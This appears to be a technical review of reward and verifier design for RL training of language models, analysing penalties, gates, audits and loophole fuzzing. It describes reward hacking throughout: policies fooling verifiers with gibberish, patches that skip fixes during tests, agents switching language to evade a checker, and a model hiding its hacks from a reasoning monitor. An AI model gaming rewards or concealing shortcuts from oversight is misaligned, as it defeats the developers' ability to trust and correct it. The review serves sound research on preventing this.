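Suppose a lenient verifier gives 0.8 for a dose within a broad range and 0.2 for a clear explanation, and a developer wants to stop it from rewarding the high-risk regimen for low-risk patients. For such a plan, partial credit would cut the 0.8 to 30% of its value, a penalty would subtract a fixed amount such as 0.5 from the total, and a veto would set the total to zero. A gate would make all credit depend on meeting the main goal, so the explanation would earn its 0.2 only if the plan suits the patient.

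| Response for a low-risk patient | Partial credit | Penalty | Veto | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable plan, clear explanation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Suitable plan, unclear explanation | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| High-risk regimen, clear explanation | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Plan valid for no patient, clear explanation | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

A suitable plan with a clear explanation earns the most in every column, so the best policy is always the same. The differences between columns matter while the model rarely finds a suitable plan. In a group of four high-risk regimens and four worthless plans, all clearly explained, partial credit or the penalty gives the high-risk regimens a GRPO advantage of +1, which makes over-treatment more likely. The veto gives them an advantage of −1, so training reinforces the worthless plans instead. The gate gives all eight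 responses the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the group.

Partial credit is suitable when the violation is a step towards the right answer, but it can also reinforce the violation before the model has found a better approach. Isomorphic verification works like a veto, because an answer that lists train names instead of giving a rule earns no more than a wrong rule.

### How large a penalty must be

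Let g be the extra reward that a violation earns on average, before any penalty. The verifier flags a violation with probability d and wrongly flags a compliant response with probability f. A penalty P then costs a violating response dP on average and a compliant one fP, so the net gain from a violation is

g − (d − f)P.

The violation stops paying when

P > g / (d − f).

If the verifier makes no detection errors, the penalty only has to exceed the gain from violating the constraint. If it catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of compliant responses, the penalty has to be about 1.4 times the gain. If it flags violations and compliant responses equally often, no penalty is large enough.

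An earlier example had a step bonus of 0.05 that went only to the high-risk regimen, which two of eight rollouts proposed. Here is what a penalty on that regimen does when the verifier always detects it:

| Penalty | Total for high-risk regimen | Total for suitable plan | Advantage of high-risk regimen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 | 1.00 | +1.73 |
| 0.04 | 1.01 | 1.00 | +1.73 |
| 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | −1.73 |
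| 0.60 | 0.45 | 1.00 | −1.73 |

A penalty just below the threshold has no effect, and one just above it works as well as one ten times larger. When a group contains only two levels of reward, GRPO's normalisation cancels the size of the difference between them, as it does with the bonus.

Adding a third reward level changes the result. If a worthless plan that earns zero replaces one of the six suitable plans, the group's average falls to about 0.87 with the 0.06 penalty. Over-treatment then has an advantage of +0.36, almost the same as the suitable plan's +0.39, so training reinforces both. With the 0.60 penalty, over-treatment's advantage is −0.79. A penalty that barely exceeds the threshold may therefore do little until the model stops making worse mistakes.

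The gain from cheating, g, also depends on how well the model does when it complies. In *Countdown-Code*, where a model could edit the puzzle or the test, a successful cheat always passed, so g was one minus the model's chance of solving the puzzle honestly. For a puzzle that the model solves 30% of the time, the penalty must therefore exceed 0.70. A penalty of 0.65 leaves a cheat with 0.35, more than the honest average of 0.30, while a penalty of 0.75 leaves it with 0.25. Khalifa and colleagues tried penalties only up to 0.75, which makes cheating unprofitable only on puzzles that the model solves more than a quarter of the time. A penalty above 1 would work on every puzzle, because a cheat would then earn less than an honest failure.

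### Format credit only for correct answers

Secondary rewards are a common source of such gains. In *QuarkMedSearch*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter agent to search the web for answers to hard medical questions, mostly in Chinese. They wanted correct answers in a set format, but found that models learned to force out an answer, even a wrong one, before running out of space, because the format alone earned credit.

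They compared two rewards. One added format credit whether or not the answer was correct. The format score rose steadily, while correctness went up and down without a clear trend, even though format made up only a small part of the reward. The other reward was gated:

| Answer | Format | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Right | 1.0 |
| Correct | Wrong | 0.8 |
| Wrong | Either | 0.0 |

With the gate, correctness and format improved together. Lin and colleagues show this comparison as training curves and don't quantify the difference. They describe the result without the gate as reward hacking, although correctness stalled and did not clearly fall.

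GRPO's normalisation magnifies a small format credit just as it does a small step bonus. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong and only one has the right format. Without the gate, that answer gets as large an advantage as a single correct answer would in a group with identical formats. The model then learns only format from questions it cannot yet answer. With the gate, all eight answers get zero reward, so none has an advantage over the others.

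A gate blocks only the plans that its check rejects. In the over-treatment example, a developer could give the step bonus only to plans that pass the lenient dose check, but the high-risk regimen passes that check, so it would still receive the bonus.

### Checks that can only subtract

Passing a secondary check need not earn a reward if the check exists only to catch bad behaviour. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) used such checks to train agents that repair software and carry out tasks in a computer terminal. The agent writes a plan with several stages and carries it out. It then receives +1 or −1 for the final result, plus a smaller reward or penalty for each stage, depending on whether that stage met its goal.

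A language model helps judge the stages, so the agent might learn to fool it. If a stage calls for repeated attempts to fix a bug, for example, the agent can run the same test several times without changing anything. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote programs that look for repeated commands, commands that do nothing and similar patterns. Each tool call scores −1 if a program flags it and 0 otherwise.

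The best possible score on these checks is zero, so that the agent cannot exploit them too. If every clean call earned even 0.01, the agent could collect more by making unnecessary calls, as the mathematics models did by padding their solutions.

The flag does not subtract a fixed amount. It caps the reward for that call at −1, so the size of the penalty depends on everything else:

| Final result | Stage goal | Clean call | Flagged call |
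|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Met | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| Success | Not met | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Failure | Met | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Failure | Not met | −1.2 | −1.2 |

A flagged call loses at least 1.5 in a successful rollout, but the penalty may be too small in a failed one. Suppose every rollout in a group fails, but one agent repeats a test and thereby convinces the judge that it met a stage's goal. Its repeated calls earn −1.0, while calls from agents that missed the goal earn −1.2. Wang and colleagues compare all calls made at the same stage, so the repeated calls score above average and become more likely. This follows from the formulas, but only the training records of failed groups could show whether agents learn to do it.

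When some but fewer than 75% of the rollouts in a group succeed, the method uses only the final result, so the flags have no effect. Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 9.89% over the original models across three benchmarks. That figure covers the whole method, including the planning and the stage rewards, so it does not measure what the flags contributed.

### Step rewards that follow domain rules

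Some professions have written rules for the reasoning as well as the answer. Reviewers who judge how far to trust a clinical trial answer a fixed series of questions, such as how the trial assigned patients to treatments. A decision tree then turns their answers into a low, moderate or high risk-of-bias rating. Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Verification*, used this procedure to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their verifier gives credit for each question the model asks in the right place, each question it answers correctly, and the final rating.

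The table compares this reward with one based only on the final rating. Each figure is a macro-F1 score, the average of the risk levels' F1 scores, so rare levels count as much as common ones.

| Test set | GRPO, rating only | GRPO, steps and rating | DAPO, rating only | DAPO, steps and rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CochraneForest | 70.2 | 76.7 | 57.3 | 60.6 |
| RoBBR Cochrane | 58.0 | 58.5 | 45.4 | 48.9 |
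| RoBBR Non-Cochrane | 45.1 | 47.2 | 43.6 | 45.3 |

The step checks helped in all six comparisons, with gains from 0.5 to 6.5 points; the paper highlights the largest. In the paper's formulas, GRPO receives one total per response under both rewards, so the improvement came from what the verifier checked rather than where in the response the model received the reward. Padding should not increase the reward, because the decision tree fixes which question comes next.

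The verifier checks whether the model's steps exactly match reference answers, but the reference answers, which a larger language model (Llama 3.1 405B) wrote for the training data, can be wrong. Pronesti and colleagues had people check these annotations, but the verifier still rewards steps that match any remaining errors. The paper also proves that GRPO favours correct reasoning on average, provided that correct reasoning already earns a higher reward than incorrect reasoning. Whether that condition holds depends on the verifier's specification.

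*SciencePRM* (Ma, 2026), a project for the same Stanford course as Teshome's, tested whether domain-specific rules work better than generic ones. The task was to analyse biological data, where an early mistake, such as choosing the wrong statistical test, can spoil the result without causing an error message. Ma used the same training program throughout and changed only the reward. The generic rules checked whether the code ran, used real data and produced an output. The domain-specific rules added six checks on methods, such as whether the agent had corrected for running many tests at once. Another version replaced the rules with a learned verifier.

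| Reward | Start | Best | End | Updates with a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 12.5% | 55.6% | 38.9% | 37 of 60 |
| Final answer and generic checks | 22.2% | 50.0% | 20.8% | 60 of 60 |
| Final answer, generic checks and domain rules | 26.4% | 44.4% | 33.3% | 60 of 60 |
| Final answer and learned domain verifier | 15.3% | 52.8% | 36.1% | 60 of 60 |

The percentages are success rates on 24 held-out tasks, averaged over three random seeds. The test is too noisy to support Ma's conclusion that domain rules beat generic checks. Domain rules ended 12.5 points higher, but the runs' starting scores already differed by up to 14 points, even though all the runs started from the same model. Rewarding only the final answer led to the highest final success rate.

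On a separate benchmark that scores the quality of the analysis, the three versions with step rewards in the table met between 45% and 52% of the criteria, compared with 25% for the version trained with the final-answer reward and 22% for the original model. The checks may explain little of this gain, because Ma also trained a version whose learned generic verifier failed to produce a readable score 98% of the time, and it still met 43% of the criteria. On a broader benchmark of data analysis, every trained version scored between 49% and 52%, slightly below the original model's 53%.

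The versions with step rewards had a signal at every update because the step scores differed even when every final answer was wrong, but this did not lead to more correct answers. With the learned verifier, success peaked at update 20 and then fell, which Ma attributes to over-optimising the step score without a KL penalty. The size of the step reward may have contributed. Each step could earn up to 0.2, and an agent could take ten turns. If a correct answer earned 1, five extra steps with perfect scores would earn as much as a correct answer.

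A gate would have removed that incentive, but also the signal from groups with no correct answer. The learned verifier was more useful for choosing among finished responses. When it picked the best of eight, the success rate rose from 18% to 46%, although perfect selection would have reached 67%.

### Penalising the act, not its description

A penalty discourages whatever triggers it, which may not be the behaviour the developer wants to stop. Suppose a verifier looks for shortcuts by reading the model's reasoning and subtracts P when the model mentions one. The model gains g − P from a shortcut it mentions and the full g from one it doesn't. For unmentioned shortcuts, the detection probability d is zero, so the threshold formula has no solution and a larger penalty only increases the advantage of not mentioning them. The verifier can also penalise a model that mentions a shortcut in order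 to reject it.

Google made this mistake by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that tend to accompany reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

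The 61% measures how often certain words appeared, so it may overstate how many open shortcuts disappeared. If the 26% increase fairly measures how often the model took shortcuts, then every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end, with silent ones rising from about 11 to 46 and open ones falling only from about 89 to 80. In a comparable run without visible reasoning to penalise, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests the penalty caused the drop, although the evidence is a single pair of runs.

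Khalifa and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing the files the model returned with the originals, so the model lost reward for cheating whether or not it mentioned the cheat. The programs in *Lean4AgenticRL* similarly check the commands the agent runs. For treatment planning, an equivalent verifier would check the dose and hormone therapy in the plan. If the verifier instead penalised reasoning that admits to exceeding the guidelines, the model could keep over-treating and leave out the admission.

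### Too much caution and too little signal

A penalty on the act can still do harm if it is too large, because the model may stop acting. Suppose an attempt to treat a patient succeeds with probability s and earns 1, breaks the constraint with probability v and loses P, and otherwise earns nothing. If doing nothing earns c on average, acting pays only when

P < (s − c) / v.

For a model that succeeds half the time and over-treats a quarter of the time, the limit on the penalty is 2 if doing nothing earns nothing. In the second version of MedAgentBench, ending every task immediately passed about 42% of them. If c, the average reward for doing nothing, is 0.4, the limit falls to 0.4. Acting then earns an average of 0.41 with a penalty of 0.35, slightly more than doing nothing, and 0.39 with a penalty of 0.45, slightly less.

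The penalty therefore has to be large enough that deliberate violations don't increase the expected reward, and small enough that honest attempts still earn more than doing nothing. Early in training, there may be no value that meets both conditions. The upper limit rises as the model improves. At 80% success and 10% over-treatment, it is 4 if doing nothing still earns 0.4. But a model that has already stopped acting produces no attempts to learn from, so it may be better to start with a small penalty and raise it later. Developers can also make inaction less rewarding, as Mantravadi and colleagues did by penalising agents that finished without opening a patient's record.

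A constraint provides less training signal as the model learns to follow it, because fewer groups of sampled responses contain a violation. If the model breaks the constraint in 5% of responses, about a third of groups of eight contain a violation. At 1%, only 8% of groups do. Once almost no groups contain violations, a KL penalty can pull the model back towards a reference model that breaks the constraint more often.

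Lin and colleagues dealt with tied groups before training by removing questions that were too easy or too hard. This saves computation, but training can no longer use those questions to check whether the model still obeys the constraint. Teshome's graded reward instead gave different scores to plans that had all passed. Wang and colleagues also added a finer signal, using the stage rewards when every rollout failed or at least 75% succeeded. If every rollout succeeds and no program flags a call, the stage rewards are the only signal. Training then favours whatever the stage judge scores highest, even when those scores are wrong.

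## When the full constraint cannot be written down

Developers can add a missing constraint to a verifier only if they know what it is and can turn it into a check. Guidelines define the risk groups for prostate cancer, so a program can check whether a plan suits the patient's group. But no guideline records how much risk of bowel damage a particular man would accept for a slightly better chance of a cure. Doctors also disagree about treatment, as the UCSF oncologists did over colon cancer.

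### Can an approximate verifier be good enough?

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, argues that every verifier for a coding agent only approximates what people want. People often discover what they expect from a program when they see one that gets it wrong, so they cannot list every requirement in advance. Training then widens the gap between what the verifier rewards and what people want, because it rewards whatever passes the check. Ideally a verifier would score enough answers for training, cover most of what people want and resist exploitation, but the team finds that each existing type falls short on at least one of these. Unit tests cover too little, language model judges are too easy to exploit, and human experts cannot score enough answers. The team concludes that developers must keep improving the verifier as the policy improves.

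Its work on software repair supports this. Agents could pass the tests by hacking, for example by finding the original fix online. On three benchmarks, they passed 28.57% of tasks by hacking and 40.22% legitimately. After the team removed training tasks whose tests did not match the instructions and monitored the agents' actions, hacked passes fell to 0.56% and legitimate passes rose to 60.53%. If these are shares of all tasks, the total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1% even though the agents solved more tasks legitimately.

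Loopholes also turn up after training has begun. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training run for groups of AI agents. The developers audited their environments beforehand but still had to merge 305 fixes across 114 code repositories during the run. One environment revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another left the correct solution in the project's version history.

The Qwen Team goes too far in calling reward hacking inevitable. It cites Skalse and colleagues, who say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. It also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide for every other program whether that program has a given behaviour. But a verifier for a limited task does not have to handle every program. The access-control verifier, for example, could test its rules on every possible request.

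An incomplete check can also be good enough, as the faulty programming tests were in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. This depends on which errors the policy can learn to reproduce and how long training lasts.

### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) show that an approximate verifier can be useful for a while and then do harm. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on open-ended medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and a language model judged which criteria the answer met. The reward was the share of criteria met, weighted by importance.

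They compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. On medical criteria, the weak judge agreed with a panel of three leading models 83% of the time and the stronger one 92%. To measure hacking, they checked every 25 steps which criteria the training judge had begun to credit since the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

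| Training judge | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science | HealthBench score: start, peak, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% | 0.214, 0.293, 0.277 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no trend | 19–28%, no trend | 0.214, 0.319, 0.316 |

Mahmoud and colleagues tested the medical models on HealthBench, which scores answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians. With the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200 and then fell while the training reward kept rising. They report that the model lost 25% of its earlier gain, but the loss is 19% when calculated from the scores they list. Training with the weak judge would have produced a real improvement if it had stopped at step 200.

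The training reward did not show when to stop training, but Mahmoud and colleagues found a better signal in the model itself. They put the rubric in the model's instructions, sampled answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became when they removed the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns to satisfy the criteria without seeing them. Under the weak judge, it stopped shrinking or grew again partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. The method needs no second judge, but it assumes that following the rubric produces good answers.

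That assumption failed even with the stronger judge. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the medical model's final answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without the rubric, they preferred the original's answers on 78.4%, the figure that Gupta and Joshi quote in their review. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

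| Quality | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Answers nearly tripled in length. A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, while the penalty for an extra mistake is limited. The original model already failed nearly two-thirds of the correctness criteria, by weight, and once an answer has failed such a criterion, adding another false statement doesn't lower its score.

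Mahmoud and colleagues therefore distinguish a verifier that misapplies the rubric from a rubric that leaves something out. A better judge fixes only the first problem, because the second is a fault in the specification. Here the missing part was not especially hard to express. Judges working without a rubric were instructed to score a long list with several mistakes below a short, accurate answer. A rubric could include the same rule, although Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether that would help.

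Those instructions also make the comparison less neutral, because they describe the trained model's main weakness. On HealthBench questions, where the answers lengthened less, the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. No doctors compared the two models' answers.

### Accurate verifiers that models learn to fool

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that accuracy on a set of labelled answers can be a poor guide for choosing a judge. In mathematics, rule-based checkers commonly reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" instead of "3 hours". On average, the rules rejected 14% of correct answers. Huang and colleagues therefore used a learned verifier to recheck every answer the rules rejected.

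The table compares three such verifiers. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that are accepted. Both are measured on answers that the rules had rejected. The next two columns show how often each verifier accepted deliberately worthless answers.

| Learned verifier | Precision | Recall | Accepts empty symbols | Accepts gibberish | Policy exploited it |
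|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B, not fine-tuned | 0.68 | 0.49 | 23.6% | 20.8% | No |
| The same model, fine-tuned to verify | 0.73 | 0.62 | 29.5% | 10.6% | Yes |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.2% | 0.0% | No |

Fine-tuning made the DeepSeek verifier more accurate. But after about 450 training steps, the policy learned to answer with a single "{" or a long string of nonsense, which the verifier accepted. The training reward rose sharply while the share of answers that GPT-4o judged correct collapsed. The labelled test could hardly have revealed this weakness, since it consisted of real attempts at problems.

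The tests with worthless answers would not have reliably identified the vulnerable verifier either. The fine-tuned version accepted gibberish half as often as the original, yet gibberish was one of the two exploits the policy found. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to exploit the original verifier, but both runs started from the same policy. Which exploit a policy found may have been due to chance, although the fine-tuned verifier also led to worse results on a second mathematics dataset.

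A verifier can be both accurate and robust. xVerify was the most accurate of the three, and its scores stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. It gives a verdict without first writing out any reasoning, so a misleading answer has less to influence.

A medical study by Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, points to another problem that accuracy does not reveal. Their agent searched medical literature before answering, and a checker then labelled each claim in the answer as supported, neutral or contradicted by what the agent had found. Leaving aside a format penalty and the checker's confidence, the reward was

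R = base score × (1 + average verdict),

where the verdicts count as +1, 0 and −1.5. Suppose the base score, which measures agreement with a reference answer, is 0.5. An answer with one supported claim earns 1.0. An answer with three supported claims and one contradicted claim earns 0.5 × (1 + 1.5/4) = 0.69. Unless the extra claims raise the base score enough, the model does better by making one safe claim.

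With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, average answer length fell from 394 characters to 130. A penalty for very short answers raised it to 216, but then 98% of responses involved no search. A bonus for searching fixed that but reduced the length to 141. When the researchers also limited the agent's searches and checks, it began to answer in Chinese, which the English-language checker could not handle properly. It stopped when they told it to use English. After each new rule blocked one shortcut, the agent found another, much as the Qwen Team's argument would lead one to expect.

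Ji and colleagues conclude that a "moderate" checker is better than a "strong" one. By "strong" they mean that the checker labelled most claims as supported (86%), not that it was accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as their weak judge. Training with the moderate checker, a small classifier that supported 54% of claims, produced answers slightly closer to those of physicians, with a similarity score of 0.600 against 0.591. That gap is within the noise of single training runs, and both scores are well above the untrained model's 0.538. When the researchers trained a different model with the same classifier, the classifier supported 85% of claims, but the model didn't develop the same series of shortcuts. A high support rate is therefore a reason to inspect the policy's answers, but it doesn't predict hacking on its own.

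### Searching for loopholes before training

Developers can search a verifier for loopholes before training a policy against it. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) does this with fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program many deliberately awkward inputs. Ray's program alters answers to simple tasks in ways that exploit common verifier mistakes, for example by mentioning the right number before giving a wrong final answer. It then runs each altered answer through a loose verifier and a stricter one. Any answer that only the loose verifier accepts points to a possible loophole.

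Ray built the loose verifiers with known bugs. They accepted 83% of wrong answers in arithmetic and 56% in programming, while the strict verifiers accepted none. Adding checks one at a time showed which ones mattered. In programming, wrong acceptances fell from 55% to 26% when the verifier stopped treating printed text as a correct result, and to zero when it also ran hidden tests. A search program that saw only the rewards found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials.

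These tests can find only the kinds of error that somebody thought to generate, and the strict verifier is an approximation too. A low error rate can also mislead. One widely used checker for structured data accepted none of 80 bad answers, but only because it failed to read any of them. Ray did not train a language model, so the study doesn't show how much hacking the fixes would prevent.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) used language models as attackers instead of a fixed list of alterations. The attacker received a real software bug and its tests, and tried to write a patch that passed the tests without fixing the bug. One patch checked whether a test was running and, if so, skipped the real fix. Rajan ran each passing patch alongside the project's own fix and counted a task as hackable if the two behaved differently on any input tried.

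| Attacker | Hackable tasks, out of 49 | Different result on a case in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |

The tasks and tests were the same in both rows, so a hackability rate depends on the attacker as well as the verifier. An audit with today's model may miss exploits that a better policy will find. The second column also includes differences that may not matter to users, which is why the rate in the third column is so much lower.

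Repairing the tests proved harder than finding the loopholes. When a language model wrote new tests to block the exploits, 61.9% of them failed on the project's own fix, so they would have penalised a correct patch. Another model, used to check whether the tests blocked the exploits, classified seven hackable tasks as repaired, but when Rajan ran the tests, only one was. Running every new test on both the correct fix and the exploit catches these mistakes. Rajan used this check to produce working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in a public training set.

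Rajan makes no claim about how hackable tasks affect training. The attackers had instructions to cheat, but a policy has to find an exploit by chance and then repeat it often enough to benefit.

### Auditing accepted answers during training

Training records may not be enough to reveal what the verifier misses. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two cases: one in which every accepted answer is correct and one in which some are wrong. The verifier gives the same scores in both, so training produces the same answers, rewards and parameter changes. A monitor that sees only these records must therefore flag hacking equally often in both cases. For the same reason, no correction based on the records alone can guarantee fewer hacks without putting correct answers at risk.

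The proof covers monitors that have no other information about the task. Mahmoud and colleagues' stopping signal could work because it also used the rubric's text and the model's ability to follow the rubric. Audits add information more directly, by running a stronger check on some of the answers the training verifier accepted.

Moya and colleagues' method, projected audit correction, starts from the direction in parameter space that would make the audited hacks less likely. That change alone could also make acceptance less likely overall. The method therefore removes the part of it that lies along g, the gradient of the acceptance probability, and adds the rest to the normal update:

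u = −λ(I − ggᵀ/‖g‖²)∇p_A.

Here p_A is the probability of the audited hacks, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the correction. Since u does not change the acceptance rate to first order, any probability it removes from hacks goes to correct answers.

The three-answer example from earlier shows the effect. The correct answer has a probability of 0.2, the hack 0.3 and the rejected answer 0.5. With λ = 3 and every hack audited, the probabilities change at these rates:

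| Update | Correct answer | Hack | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier reward only | +0.032 | +0.063 | +0.095 |
| With unprojected correction | +0.054 | −0.148 | −0.094 |
| With projected correction | +0.117 | −0.022 | +0.095 |

The unprojected correction reduces the hack faster, but most of the probability goes to the rejected answer. In this example, the projected correction only starts to make the hack less likely above about λ = 2.2.

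The guarantee assumes that the training verifier accepts every correct answer, that the audits cover all the hacks the policy produces, and that training follows the exact gradient. The method also worked when these conditions held only roughly. In the last-pair experiment, GRPO alone ended with 2.2% of answers correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the researchers audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. A quarter was probably enough because the hack was mainly copying the hint, so making the audited copies less likely also made the unaudited ones less likely.

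Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, keep the standard GRPO update and change which answers to audit and what reward a hack receives when the audit catches it. Their method has four steps:

1. Score every answer with the cheap verifier and count the passes in each group.
2. Sort the groups that have at least one pass, starting with those that have the fewest.
3. Audit every passing answer in one group after another until the budget, a fixed fraction of all passing answers, runs out.
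4. If a pass earns a and an ordinary failure earns b, give each caught hack 2b − a, then compute the advantages as usual.

Groups with few passes are audited first because GRPO reinforces a rare pass most strongly. In a group of 16, a hack has an advantage of +3.87 if it is the only pass and +0.58 if it is one of twelve. The reward 2b − a puts a caught hack as far below a failure as it had been above one. In a group of four hacks and twelve failures, the hacks have an advantage of +1.73 without an audit. If caught hacks earned the same reward as failures, all 16 rewards would be equal and the model would learn nothing from the group. With the reward 2b − a, the hacks' advantage becomes −1.73.

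The researchers prove that this order leaves the least total advantage on hacks among methods that audit whole groups, choose those groups only by their number of passes, and use one fixed penalty. The proof covers a single update and assumes that the value of an audit does not rise with the number of passes.

They tested the method on programming problems in which a model could replace the grader's test function with its own. At the start, about 24% of answers were hacks. With a budget for auditing one-third of passing answers, the hacking rate fell close to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. Auditing groups in random order, with the same penalty and budget rule, used almost twice as many audits, and the hacking rate was between 36% and 52% in the last ten of 40 steps. In *Countdown-Code*, the new method used 28% as many audits as a full audit, and its accuracy on unseen puzzles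 stayed within about two points of the full audit's accuracy.

The budget still has to be large enough. With a budget of a tenth of passing answers, two runs ended with hacking at 40% and 45%, but with a budget of a fifth, hacking nearly disappeared. The method also cannot help a group in which every answer is the same hack, because lowering all the rewards equally leaves the group saturated.

### When the auditor can be wrong

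In these experiments, the stronger check was a program that compared digits, checked arithmetic or ran a full set of tests. Li and colleagues assume that this check is reliable, and warn that training would push the policy towards any hacks it missed. The check could also reject correct answers, and their choice of groups makes this problem worse. If only one answer in a group of eight passes and it is correct, its advantage is +2.65. If the auditor wrongly flags that answer as a hack, its advantage becomes −2.65. Such groups come from hard prompts, where the model has few correct answers to learn from.

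Outside such tasks, it can be difficult to show that the stronger judge is stronger. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how well their judges agreed with human experts. The three panel members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100, and GPT-OSS-120B, the training judge they were supposed to audit, scored 80. The panel members therefore matched the experts only about as closely as the training judge did. The panel may have been wrong to count some of the credit in the GPT-OSS-120B runs as exploitation, even though all three members had to agree. Rajan's reference fixes were also imperfect, since in 15 cases the model's patch followed the bug description more closely than the official fix did.

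Oncologists are the natural auditors of treatment plans, but they disagree with one another. With a single auditor, the model would learn that doctor's preferences, including any tendency to over-treat. A hospital could instead penalise only the plans that every auditor rejects. Contested plans would then earn the same reward as widely accepted ones, and a small bonus for another feature, such as longer explanations, could again determine which treatment the model learns to recommend.
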